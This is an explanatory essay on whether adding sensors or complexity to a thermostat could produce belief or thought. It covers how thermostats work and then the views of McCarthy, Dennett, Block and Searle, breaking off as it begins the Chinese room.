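# Would a thermostat with more sensors begin to think? Essence and complexity in the philosophy of mind

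## What a thermostat does and what is being asked about it

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by switching a furnace on and off. Philosophers and computer scientists use it as a test case for theories of mind because it is about the simplest machine that senses something and acts on what it senses. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, replied that a theory with this consequence fails to distinguish minds from other things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a thermostat given an eye, an ear, some knowledge of geography and more to do would gradually become more like us. They disagree about whether adding to such a device could ever produce something that thinks, and about which additions would matter.

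### How the device works

The older wall-mounted kind contains a strip of two metals, typically brass and steel, bonded face to face. Both metals lengthen as they warm, and brass lengthens more. A piece of metal of length L₀ that warms by ΔT grows by

ΔL = α L₀ ΔT

where α, the coefficient of linear expansion, depends on the metal. Nave, in *Bimetallic Strips*, gives typical values of 19 millionths per degree Celsius for brass and 13 for steel. If a strip 10 cm long warms by one degree, the brass on its own would grow by 0.0019 mm and the steel by 0.0013 mm. The bond prevents the two from sliding past each other, so the strip curls, with the brass on the outside of the curve. UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip*, a demonstration page from the University of California, Santa Barbara, adds the detail that makes the thing practical: the end of the strip moves much further than either metal lengthens.

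In a thermostat the strip usually forms a spiral. One end attaches to the temperature dial and connects to a power source. The loose end sits near a contact that leads to the furnace controls. As the room cools, the spiral changes shape until the loose end touches the contact, which closes the circuit and starts the furnace. As the room warms, the end pulls away and the furnace stops. Turning the dial shifts the spiral, so the contact closes at a different temperature. Many models also have an anticipator, a short wire that gently heats the spiral while the furnace runs, so that the furnace stops a little early and the room does not overshoot the set temperature.

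If the contact opened and closed at exactly the same temperature, the furnace would switch on and off with every small fluctuation, a fault that engineers call chattering. The cure is a dead band, a gap between the temperature that starts the furnace and the temperature that stops it. The course notes *Relay Control* give the rule for a target temperature and a margin d on either side of it:

- at or below the target minus d, the furnace is on;
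- at or above the target plus d, the furnace is off;
- anywhere between, the furnace stays as it was.

For home heating the notes put d at 0.5 to 1 degree Fahrenheit, or roughly a quarter to a half of a degree Celsius. With a target of 20 °C and d at half a degree, an invented evening might go like this:

| Time | Room (°C) | Contact | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 21.0 | open | off |
| 6:30 | 20.0 | open | off |
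| 7:00 | 19.5 | closes | on |
| 7:10 | 20.0 | closed | on |
| 7:20 | 20.5 | opens | off |
| 7:50 | 20.0 | open | off |

The room is at 20.0 °C three times, and the furnace is off, then on, then off again. So the temperature and the setting do not determine what the device does. It also depends on whether the contact is open or closed, which is one bit of information. The bend of the strip varies smoothly, but it depends only on the current temperature, and the dial stays where the householder left it. Apart from the slight warmth of the anticipator, that bit is all the thermostat retains from its own past. A room that has been at 19 °C for a week and a room that reached 19 °C a minute ago leave it in the same state.

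### Purpose without a mind

Devices of this kind entered philosophy through *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. The three wanted to make the idea of purpose respectable in science again. It had fallen out of favour because it seemed to need a later event (reaching the goal) to cause an earlier one. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a machine meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The predictor was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of error.

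The key notion is negative feedback, a form of control in which a measured departure from a target triggers action that reduces it. The distance from the goal at this moment is a physical quantity that can drive a motor or open a valve, so nothing in the future has to act on the machine. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore count a torpedo that steers by signals from its target as purposeful in its own right. They do not count a clock, because although somebody designed it for a purpose, its running does not tend towards any final condition.

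Wiener discusses the thermostat in his later book *Cybernetics* (1948), not in the essay. He compares it with a railway signal tower, where a signalman pulls a lever to move a switch and an indicator called a telltale shows whether the switch has moved or frozen in place. That feedback loop includes a person, while a house thermostat's does not.

Machines and living things can both overcorrect, which made the comparison between them more than a figure of speech. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, can sit still, but when he lifts a glass of water his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth. A light-seeking machine that overcorrects misses its target in the same way, and Wiener notes that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing similarly.

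The 1943 essay makes a modest claim. It calls behaviour purposeful if the behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and it admits that this wording is vague. Its method is to study what goes into an object and what comes out, deliberately ignoring how the object works inside. The essay says that no qualitative difference between machines and organisms has appeared so far, but also that a study of inner structure reveals deep differences. It ascribes no beliefs to the torpedo. Philosophers still took notice, and a few years later Taylor answered the essay at length in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. If a target and an error signal are enough for purpose, we still need an account of what more a thermostat would need to believe something about the room.

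### Being about, believing, thinking, feeling

Four notions come up constantly in this debate, and a device might have one of them without the others.

Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Despite its name, it is not limited to intentions to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* also lists hopes, judgments, love and hatred. Pictures and words have it too, at least when a person uses them to convey what she is thinking.

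A belief is a state that represents the world as being some way and that can be true or false. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. A thing can have intentionality, or be about something, without having beliefs. For example, a picture of a dog is about a dog but has no beliefs.

Thought is the use of such states in reasoning, where one leads to another because of what they are about. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that rain makes the path slippery, concludes that the path is slippery. This step is sensible because of the content of the first two beliefs. A person can also hold a belief without reasoning from it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute even when she is not thinking about it. Philosophers call this a standing belief. Most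 of a person's beliefs are like this at any given time.

Experience means consciousness, in the sense that there is something it is like to be in a state such as feeling cold. Whether thought can occur without experience is much more contested than the other two separations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes one candidate, a computer program that produces understanding without consciousness, and notes that this option is open only to people who reject Searle's close link between the two. The case for experience without thought is easier to make. Searle points out that anxiety with no particular object is felt but isn't about anything.

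These become separate questions when applied to the thermostat. Is the bend in the strip about the room's temperature, rather than merely varying with it? If so, does the device take the room to be cold, and could it be wrong? Does that state ever combine with another because of what the two mean? Is there anything it is like to be the strip? Someone could answer yes to the first question and no to the rest without contradiction, and many writers on the subject take a position of this kind.

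Searle attacks a position he calls strong AI, which claims that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and that the program explains how human minds work. He has no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer only as a useful tool for studying the mind. A thermostat made from brass and steel runs no program, so it is not an example of strong AI. It comes into the argument because McCarthy's reason for attributing beliefs to problem-solving machines seemed to apply to the thermostat too.

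### More of what?

"A thermostat with more sensors" is an imprecise idea, because a designer could add at least four things that do different jobs.

An engineer could add sensors to the thermostat by wiring nine more on-off switches in series with the strip's contact, one for humidity, one for an open window and so on, so that the furnace runs only when all ten are closed. The device would then respond to 1,024 combinations of readings and run the furnace in exactly one of them. If the new switches don't store past readings, its memory would still be the single bit it had before.

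Adding computing power can also leave a thermostat's behavior unchanged. The program in *Relay Control* checks the temperature once a second and applies the rule in a few lines of code. A chip that checked it a million times a second would still turn the furnace on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C.

The designer could also give the device more to do. UCSB Physics describes thermostats with a second contact on the other side of the strip, which starts a cooling system when the house gets too hot. Further outputs might close the blinds or telephone a repairman.

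Changing how the device is organised is different from adding parts to it. A thermostat could record how long the house takes to warm up in different weather and adjust its switching points accordingly, so that what it does tonight depends on how last week's settings worked out. An anticipator also stops the furnace early, but nothing in it changes after it stops the furnace at the wrong time. The learning thermostat might contain fewer parts than the ten-switch model.

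This is why complexity needs to be split into two kinds. Complexity of amount is how many parts, inputs or operations a system has. Complexity of organisation is how the parts depend on one another, including whether the system learns. The ten-switch thermostat has more complexity of amount than the ordinary one, but hardly any more complexity of organisation.

Rosenblueth and colleagues had already drawn a similar distinction. They wrote that a machine meant to intercept a moving light needs both a photoelectric cell and a structure adequate for interpreting the cell's output. They guessed that the organisation of a rat's or a dog's nervous system keeps it from more elaborate prediction. But the two kinds of complexity depend on each other. In their account, a bloodhound follows a trail without predicting where it leads, because scent gives it information only about distance, and no reorganisation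 of the dog's brain could extract information that the scent does not carry. Dennett's enriched thermostat gets new senses, knowledge and abilities all at once, so if it strikes us as more of a believer than the original, we cannot tell from the example alone which addition is responsible.

### Two answers

According to the degree view, thermostats and people differ in how much they have of the same thing. There need not be a point between them where belief begins, just as there need not be a particular hair whose loss makes a man bald. People who hold this view can still disagree about whether a device becomes more like a person by having more parts or by having them organised in a certain way.

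On the essence view, thought requires a property that more parts, inputs or computation cannot by themselves supply. A thermostat without this property does not think at all, and neither does a machine without it that has a billion times as many parts. The view allows for degrees of understanding among things that have the property. Searle says that he understands English well, French less well and German even less, while his car and his adding machine understand nothing.

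One version of the essence view appeals to something like a soul. In the early eighteenth century, Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on other parts and nothing to explain a perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, not to a compound or a machine. Searle's version is entirely physical. He takes intentionality to be a biological product of the brain, comparable to lactation or photosynthesis, and leaves it to experiment whether some other chemistry could produce it. He says an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would obviously be able to think.

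## McCarthy and Dennett: belief as a matter of degree

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, began with a practical problem. A program that plans trips has to work out what a travel agent and an airline's reservation computer know, so it needs rules for ascribing knowledge and belief to both people and machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) proposed some rules of this kind and used the thermostat to illustrate them in the simplest case.

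### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information as it would about a person. He calls the ascription useful when it helps someone understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it. For a thermostat, the ascription is easy to check but hardly worth making, because anyone can learn how the device works without it. He admits that he defends ascribing beliefs to thermostats partly to provoke.

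The reverse is true of large programs. Even a programmer who has the complete code usually can't observe what state the program is in at a given moment, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly to help. McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users, which won't run somebody's job. Perhaps the system believes that the user has used up his quota or that his job has just run. An operator can test these guesses without knowing much about the code.

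To state exactly what a machine believes, McCarthy uses a predicate B(s, p), which is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. The sentences belong to our language, and nothing like them need exist inside the machine. For a thermostat that switches the heat one degree either side of its setting, the simplest predicate covers three sentences:

- a degree or more below the setting, the thermostat believes "The room is too cold";
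- a degree or more above it, "The room is too hot";
- anywhere between, "The room is OK".

The third belief corresponds to the dead band, the temperature range in which the thermostat leaves the furnace as it was. McCarthy also ascribes one goal to the thermostat, that the room should be OK, but no other beliefs. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language.

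Someone could invent a different predicate for the same device, so McCarthy needs a way to tell good predicates from bad ones. He doubts that any single formula could pick out the beliefs of every possible machine. He instead gives what he calls a second-order definition, a list of standards for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The set should contain the obvious consequences of its members, be as consistent as possible, and change reasonably as information comes in. Combined with the machine's goals, it should explain what the machine does. It should also be as small as the other standards allow. This keeps us from ascribing beliefs to stones, which neither change nor act.

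The thermostat meets several of these standards trivially. Its beliefs come from observation and lead to action that serves its goal, and there are too few of them to cause trouble. But McCarthy says it does no reasoning. If thought means using beliefs in reasoning, his thermostat has beliefs but does not think. He does not claim that it has experiences. When he discusses self-consciousness in machines, he treats awareness as believing certain sentences, which leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be the machine.

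In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy says that having beliefs is not primarily a matter of complexity. A car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to find any beliefs or goals to ascribe to it. So on his view, adding parts to a thermostat would not automatically bring it closer to having beliefs. Having beliefs depends instead on whether the machine's states fit a pattern of taking in information and acting on it.

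McCarthy also describes a breakdown in his own house, where the upstairs became too hot because a stuck valve kept a controller from turning off the hot water. The question had been whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold, but neither had made a mistake. He says that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded and would report failures. His system had no such knowledge, although it was physically capable of the workaround that he and his family used, which was to let the whole house cool and then warm both floors together.

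### The candle, the number system and Grandpa

Searle had taken the claim that thermostats have beliefs as proof that something was wrong with the theory behind it. McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He denied that his view ascribes beliefs to telephones, light switches and calculators. Ascribing beliefs to a system makes sense only where it is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, which is sometimes the case with thermostats. He gives the example of telling a child that a candle held beneath the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot, so it will shut the furnace off. The child can correctly predict what the furnace will do from what she already knows about people being fooled, without knowing anything about brass and steel.

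Calling this a false belief about the room involves a choice, however. The strip above the candle really is hot, so we could instead say that the thermostat correctly registers the temperature of its immediate surroundings, which is no longer a reliable indication of the temperature of the room. We say that the thermostat has a false belief about the room because we installed it to control the room.

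McCarthy also compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a single object, but a system for counting larger sets includes 0 and 1. Without them, 10 minus 9 would have no answer. He thought a formal theory of belief likewise has to treat the simple cases along with the interesting ones.

This comparison explains why a theorist would want to include thermostats, but it can't show that they belong. We count 0 and 1 as numbers because they obey the same laws of addition and multiplication as 1,000. But Searle disputes that one set of laws covers both thermostats and people. Some of McCarthy's own standards, such as drawing obvious consequences, barely apply to a device with three unconnected beliefs.

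His popular article *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) puts more weight on usefulness. It quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control unit left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and lower the blanket's temperature. McCarthy says the manufacturer could have left out the quotation marks. He then imagines a "fancy" temperature controller that might be sold in ten or twenty years. It knows the temperature and humidity each family member likes and detects who is in the room. When several people are there, it works out a compromise that takes into account who most recently had to put up with a climate he dislikes. It may even have a formula for social rank, based on how loudly people speak. Shops now sell thermostats that do some of this.

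Suppose you find yourself in an uncomfortable room with this controller and haven't read the technical appendix. McCarthy suggests four hypotheses:

1. It is trying to do the right thing, but a valve is stuck.
2. It regards Grandpa as more important than you and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in.
3. It has mistaken you for Grandpa.
4. It has forgotten what climate you like.

Each hypothesis suggests a different remedy, such as calling a plumber or telling the controller that Grandpa is out. With a plain thermostat, hypotheses about Grandpa would be useless, because it has no state that depends on who is in the room. The fancy controller does have such states, so describing it in mental terms helps householders find remedies that few of them could find any other way. McCarthy concludes that machines have mental qualities to differing extents. He prefers to ascribe these qualities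 one at a time, and he warns that people easily fool themselves when they want to believe something.

### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, reaches a similar position by asking how we predict what things will do. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, you work out what a thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. A cook uses this stance to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips, but predicting what it would do if pumped full of liquid helium would require the physical stance.

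The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. You work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. You start by assuming that it believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. You attribute a false belief only when something unusual in its history explains the error, as in McCarthy's candle example. The strategy works on people nearly all the time. Dennett also applies it to chess computers, clams and thermostats. Seen this way, a clam stays shut until it is convinced that danger has passed, and a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough.

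Dennett then claims that any system is a believer in the fullest sense of the word if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to being one.

The obvious objection to this claim is that it makes everything a believer. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the intentional stance doesn't help us predict its behaviour. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and complicated computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

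This answer seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. Robert Nozick suggested that Martians might be so intelligent that they could predict people in the same way, by calculating the path of every particle. From their point of view, we might then have no beliefs. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had much the same effect on the market. All of these movements are ways of ordering the shares, and that pattern exists whether or not any observer uses it.

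The reply is a stronger case for ascribing beliefs to people than to thermostats. McCarthy notes that his three beliefs fit all possible thermostats, however they measure temperature. Here too, a list of materials would miss the pattern, but the design stance captures it without mentioning beliefs. The description "this device turns the heat on below one temperature and off above another" is true of both a metal strip and a chip. Dennett himself calls the intentional reading of a thermostat a handy crutch for people of limited mechanical aptitude, and the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention.

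### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett begins by granting the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, more than McCarthy's three. It can believe that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is running or not, and that switching on the boiler is the way to warm the room. But he says this gives the thermostat too much credit, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. So he replaces those words with letters, which he calls dummy predicates. The thermostat can then believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K.

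In a house, A is the room, F is warm, G is cold and K is switching on the boiler. If the same control mechanism is connected to a float and an inlet valve, A becomes a water tank, F is full, G is empty and K is opening the valve. If it is connected to a speedometer and a throttle, it regulates a train, with F for fast and G for slow. The inside of the mechanism is the same in each case, so its states alone don't determine whether it has beliefs about warmth, water or speed.

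Dennett then gives the device an eye of sorts that can pick out people huddled and shivering in the room, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He adds some facts about geography, so that it can conclude it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy the fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

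The table shows how the possible jobs change as the additions accumulate. The tank, the train and the heated room are Dennett's examples. The fan, the mine and the electrically heated house are invented examples that help distinguish the steps.

| Device | Fill a tank or drive a train | Control a fan that blows on people | Heat a workshop deep in a mine | Heat a Winnipeg house electrically | Heat a Winnipeg house with a boiler |
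|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain controller | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| with the eye | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| and the ear | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| and the geography | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| and the fuel-buying | no | no | no | no | yes |

A device that relies on an eye to detect shivering will go wrong if it controls the level in a tank, because nobody shivers when a tank is half empty. It could still control a fan, since people do shiver in a strong draught. Adding an ear to hear occupants report the temperature in degrees rules out the fan, because those reports don't give the strength of the draught. A device that predicts cold because it is December will misjudge a chamber deep underground, where the temperature stays much the same all year. A device that orders fuel for an electrically heated house will order oil that the house can't use.

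Dennett also makes this point in terms of logic, where a model of a set of sentences matches their symbols to things so that all the sentences are true. A few rules about A, F, G and K have a great many models. Each addition to the thermostat brings new rules that use the same letters, so fewer models satisfy them all. The additions also allow a state that used only to trip a switch to follow from other states and serve as a premise for further conclusions. This dependence among states is a step from belief towards thought.

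The number of models never falls to one. The last device in the table would work in any boiler-heated house in Winnipeg, so its organisation doesn't determine which boiler its states are about. Dennett answers that the plain thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is attached to it. He says something similar of people. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your cellar because of where you live. He borrows Hilary Putnam's thought experiment of a Twin Earth, identical to ours except in some respect that we can't detect. If someone swapped you with your double there, you would not notice, just as the plain controller operates in the same way when it is filling a tank. A thermostat's twin world has to contain only something that rises and falls, but yours would have to match almost everything you can perceive, or you would change state dramatically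 on arrival.

McCarthy had made a related point with ciphers, which Dennett cites with approval. In a simple substitution cipher, a short message can have many solutions. XQX, for example, might stand for DAD, MUM, POP or EYE. A page of text in the same cipher almost never has two unrelated solutions that both make sense. A plain thermostat's behaviour is like the three-letter message, and a person's behaviour is like a very long text.

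Dennett therefore concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat turns into a system that really represents the world around it. A simple thermostat has a minimally demanding representation of the world, a fancier one has a more demanding representation, a household robot would have a still more demanding one, and the series eventually reaches us. The same principles of interpretation apply throughout the series, and the differences are of degree.

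### The cost of the additions

For Dennett, a thermostat needs more than extra sensors to become a mind. An eye that could detect only shivering objects would be a simple addition, but he specifies a general, multipurpose visual system, which he says will require vastly complicating the device's inner structure.

He adds that inner complexity grows far faster than the abilities it supports. Ten percent more inputs, or ten percent more words to recognise, tends to multiply the complexity of the design by orders of magnitude. An eye with 100 cells, each light or dark, can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Adding ten cells multiplies that number by 1,024. If each state might call for a different response, a designer can't list them all. A thermostat with ten switches in series avoids this problem only because it responds the same way to every combination but one.

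Brains have somehow solved this problem. They are finite, compact and fast, yet they can learn new behaviour and vocabulary almost without limit. Dennett infers that they must use an economical system of representation that can be extended indefinitely, and he notes that our only model of such a system is human language. He therefore recommends the hypothesis that thinking uses a language-like inner code, though he stresses that it could be false. The enriched thermostat needs complex organisation, because complexity that came only from adding more parts would overwhelm any machine anyone tried to build.

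Dennett's last qualification is that thermostats and people differ so greatly in degree that understanding how a simple system works inside gives very little basis for understanding how a complex one does. We can learn from the thermostat what it means to ascribe a belief, but not much about the machinery that makes a person worth ascribing beliefs to.

In later work, Dennett summed up his outlook as "competence without comprehension". Evolution and computers both produce systems that do clever things without understanding what they do, and Dennett held that understanding itself grows out of many such abilities. This view keeps the continuity of the 1981 argument while allowing that a thermostat comprehends nothing.

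### Does the definition leave out what reasoning needs?

One objection accepts that McCarthy can use the word "belief" as he likes but doubts that his usage will help anyone build a thinking machine. Human beliefs can, among other things, be strong or weak, change under argument, and conflict with other beliefs in ways the believer notices. McCarthy's thermostat has only a state that varies with the temperature and leads to action. A machine built to that definition might satisfy it completely and still be unable to reason, because the definition leaves out properties that reasoning needs. The more properties of human belief a machine shares, the more confident we should be that it can reason.

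McCarthy has a partial answer, since his full list of standards requires much more than the thermostat does, including drawing consequences, staying consistent and making sincere statements. He also complained that others ascribed too much. Dennett had credited chess programs with beliefs in a 1971 paper, but McCarthy thought the programs' mental structures were more limited than that. He wrote that their beliefs were almost always about particular positions, and that many of their weaknesses came from believing almost no general propositions about chess. No program in 1979 could represent the thought that Black has a backward pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. McCarthy regarded closing the gap between having some beliefs and being able to reason with general ones as a major unsolved problem.

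The objection allows that a machine could reason without having every property of human belief. It could presumably reason without ever holding a belief nervously, for example. But we still have to find out which properties matter, and the thermostat can't help us because it lacks nearly all of them. Even if McCarthy is right that we can legitimately ascribe beliefs to thermostats, it doesn't follow that the way to build a thinking machine is to add more states of the kind a thermostat has.

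### A machine that looks everything up

A second objection challenges the idea that behaviour settles whether something thinks. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that would converse as sensibly as a person but, he argues, would not think. He is arguing against a definition of intelligence inspired by the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason.

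Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them and records on tape those in which the second speaker's contributions make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types out the fourth. It has a sensible answer to whatever the judge says. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit it shows belongs to the programmers who thought of the jokes.

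A much smaller version shows the size of the table. Allow a vocabulary of 10,000 words and let the whole exchange last only 100 words. There are 10,000 choices for each place, so the number of possible exchanges is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ or so atoms. Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ entries would be gibberish that the programmers could throw away, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10³⁰⁰ would remain. A cleverer design stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half the words, this takes up to 10²⁰⁰ entries, still far too many to store. Block's rough figure for an hour of conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

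The example is awkward for Dennett. Someone taking the intentional stance would predict the machine's side of the conversation about as well as Aunt Bertha's. If being predictable in this way is all it takes to be a believer, the machine has beliefs about her garden and her nephew. Yet the machine answers only by matching one string of letters against others, and none of its states leads to another because of what those states are about.

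One reply, based on Dennett's point about growing complexity, is that nobody could build Block's machine, so anything real that talks this well must work in some other way. Block answers that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Predictability therefore faces a counterexample if Dennett means it as a definition of belief, but it survives as a guide to belief in the machines and animals we could actually meet, because in a finite universe wide-ranging sensible behaviour is strong evidence of an economical inner organisation.

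Someone could also amend the definition to require that a system give sensible answers without this explosive growth. Block says this concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He adds that the amendment is hard to word. If the system must avoid explosive growth altogether, people may fail the test, because our brains may only postpone it long enough to get by. If postponing it is enough, a trimmed-down table might pass.

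The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies differently. He supposes that cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind, leaving experience aside. An automatic procedure could then turn this program into a table by working out its reply to every possible input in advance. Programmers often speed up software by storing answers ahead of time, and nobody says that this changes what the software is doing. McDermott argues that we should therefore grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. The argument weakens Block's claim that the machine obviously lacks thought, but it depends on such a program being possible. A defender of Block can also say that any thinking took place while the computer was compiling the table, and none takes place when the machine looks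 up an answer.

The lookup-table example is a weaker objection to McCarthy than to Dennett. McDermott credits McCarthy with first mentioning the argument, in 1956, and reports that he and the mathematician Claude Shannon held that year that a definition of thinking must involve how a machine arrives at its responses. McCarthy's predicate B(s, p) accordingly refers to the machine's internal states. His published standards might still count the table as having beliefs. An ingenious defender could assign the table, at each point in the conversation, the beliefs Aunt Bertha would have, and these beliefs would be consistent and change sensibly as the judge supplied information.

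If designers added only complexity of amount to a thermostat, it would become Block's machine, which stores a response for every possible input and has nothing that connects one response to another. Block doesn't conclude that machines can't think. He expects that anyone who builds an intelligent machine will do so by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, he says, just as ours is our own even though our parents had a large part in producing it.

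## Searle: why more sensors give a machine no understanding

Block allows that a machine could think if it had the right internal organisation. In his 1980 article, Searle denies that such organisation is enough if it is only a program. He comments on McCarthy's thermostat and also discusses a computer fitted with a camera and limbs, which is the closest he comes to considering a thermostat with more sensors.

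### What a real belief would need

Searle asks what it would take to show that a "hunk of metal on the wall" has real beliefs. He says a real belief has propositional content, conditions of satisfaction and a direction of fit. The propositional content is what the believer takes to be so, for example that the room is warm. The conditions of satisfaction are whatever would make the belief true. Direction of fit concerns what has to change when mind and world disagree. If the room is cold, the belief that it is warm is wrong, but the desire for it to be warm is not, and the room has to change to satisfy it. A real belief can also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. Searle says the thermostat is not a candidate for having such beliefs.

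The thermostat comes closer to having a direction of fit than Searle suggests. Its strip has to follow the temperature of the room, and the temperature has to follow the dial, so we could call the bend of the strip a belief and the dial setting a desire. But nothing in the thermostat corresponds to the strength of a belief. How far the strip bends depends on how cold the room is, not on any degree of confidence that it is cold.

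Searle asserts without argument that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not. He holds that any theory denying this is false, but he doesn't claim to refute McCarthy here.

Searle argues that McCarthy's claim would be fatal to strong AI even if it were true. A science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and it can't do so if the mind is everywhere. The distinction also has to lie in the systems themselves. If it depended on how we looked at them, anybody could decide that people have no minds and that hurricanes do.

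This argument moves too quickly from having beliefs to having a mind. McCarthy attributes three beliefs to his thermostat but no reasoning, so his theory still distinguishes it from people, just as chemists distinguish hydrogen from uranium while classing both as elements.

A more important question is whether we can assume that thermostats have no beliefs. Critics replied that people once found it just as obvious that the earth was flat and that tables were solid. Searle answered, in the same issue of the journal, that physicists had discovered something new about the inside of tables, whereas we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats. He is right that nobody expects to find anything surprising inside a thermostat, but McCarthy would agree with him about what is inside. They disagree about whether the word "belief" applies to it, and more facts about the thermostat's parts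 won't settle that.

Searle also considered the possibility that a future science would place thermostats and people on a single continuum. He said that even then, under our present concept of belief, people would have beliefs and thermostats would not. So he could accept that we share some property with thermostats and have far more of it, as long as nobody calls that property belief.

### Intrinsic, derived and "as-if"

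Searle argues that people find it natural to say thermostats have beliefs because our tools are extensions of our purposes. We build an automatic door to open when somebody approaches, so we say that the door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He thinks such remarks are harmless metaphors, and that McCarthy's mistake is to take one literally.

In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle divided statements about intentionality into three kinds. Some report intrinsic intentionality, which a state has by itself, as when somebody is thirsty. Some report derived intentionality, as when we say that a French sentence means "I am thirsty". The sentence really does have that meaning, but only because French speakers use it that way. Others are "as-if" statements, as when a gardener says that the lawn is thirsty. Nobody supposes that the lawn is in any mental state.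 A household thermostat gives us an example of each:

| Statement | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The householder believes that the room is cold | intrinsic | the householder's own state of mind |
| The mark "20" on the dial means 20 °C | derived | the conventions of people who make and read dials |
| The thermostat believes that the room is cold | as-if | nothing mental in the thermostat; this is a figure of speech |

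Searle argued that we need an "as-if" category to separate things that have minds from things that only behave as if they do. Without it, we would have to say that rivers have minds, because water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom.

He also denied that intrinsic intentionality appears once a system's activity becomes rich enough. In his 1980 reply to his critics, he said that a car engine has no intentionality, though it does many things an observer could treat as meaningful, while a human infant does very few such things and already has intentionality. This directly challenges the degree view, but it relies on our agreeing about engines and infants before we have a theory of either.

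### The Chinese room

The remarks about thermostats are a digression from the article's main argument, which is about programs. The article's example is the work of Roger Schank, a Yale researcher whose group wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a program with stored information about restaurants can print the answer we would expect from a person, even though the answer isn't stated in the story.

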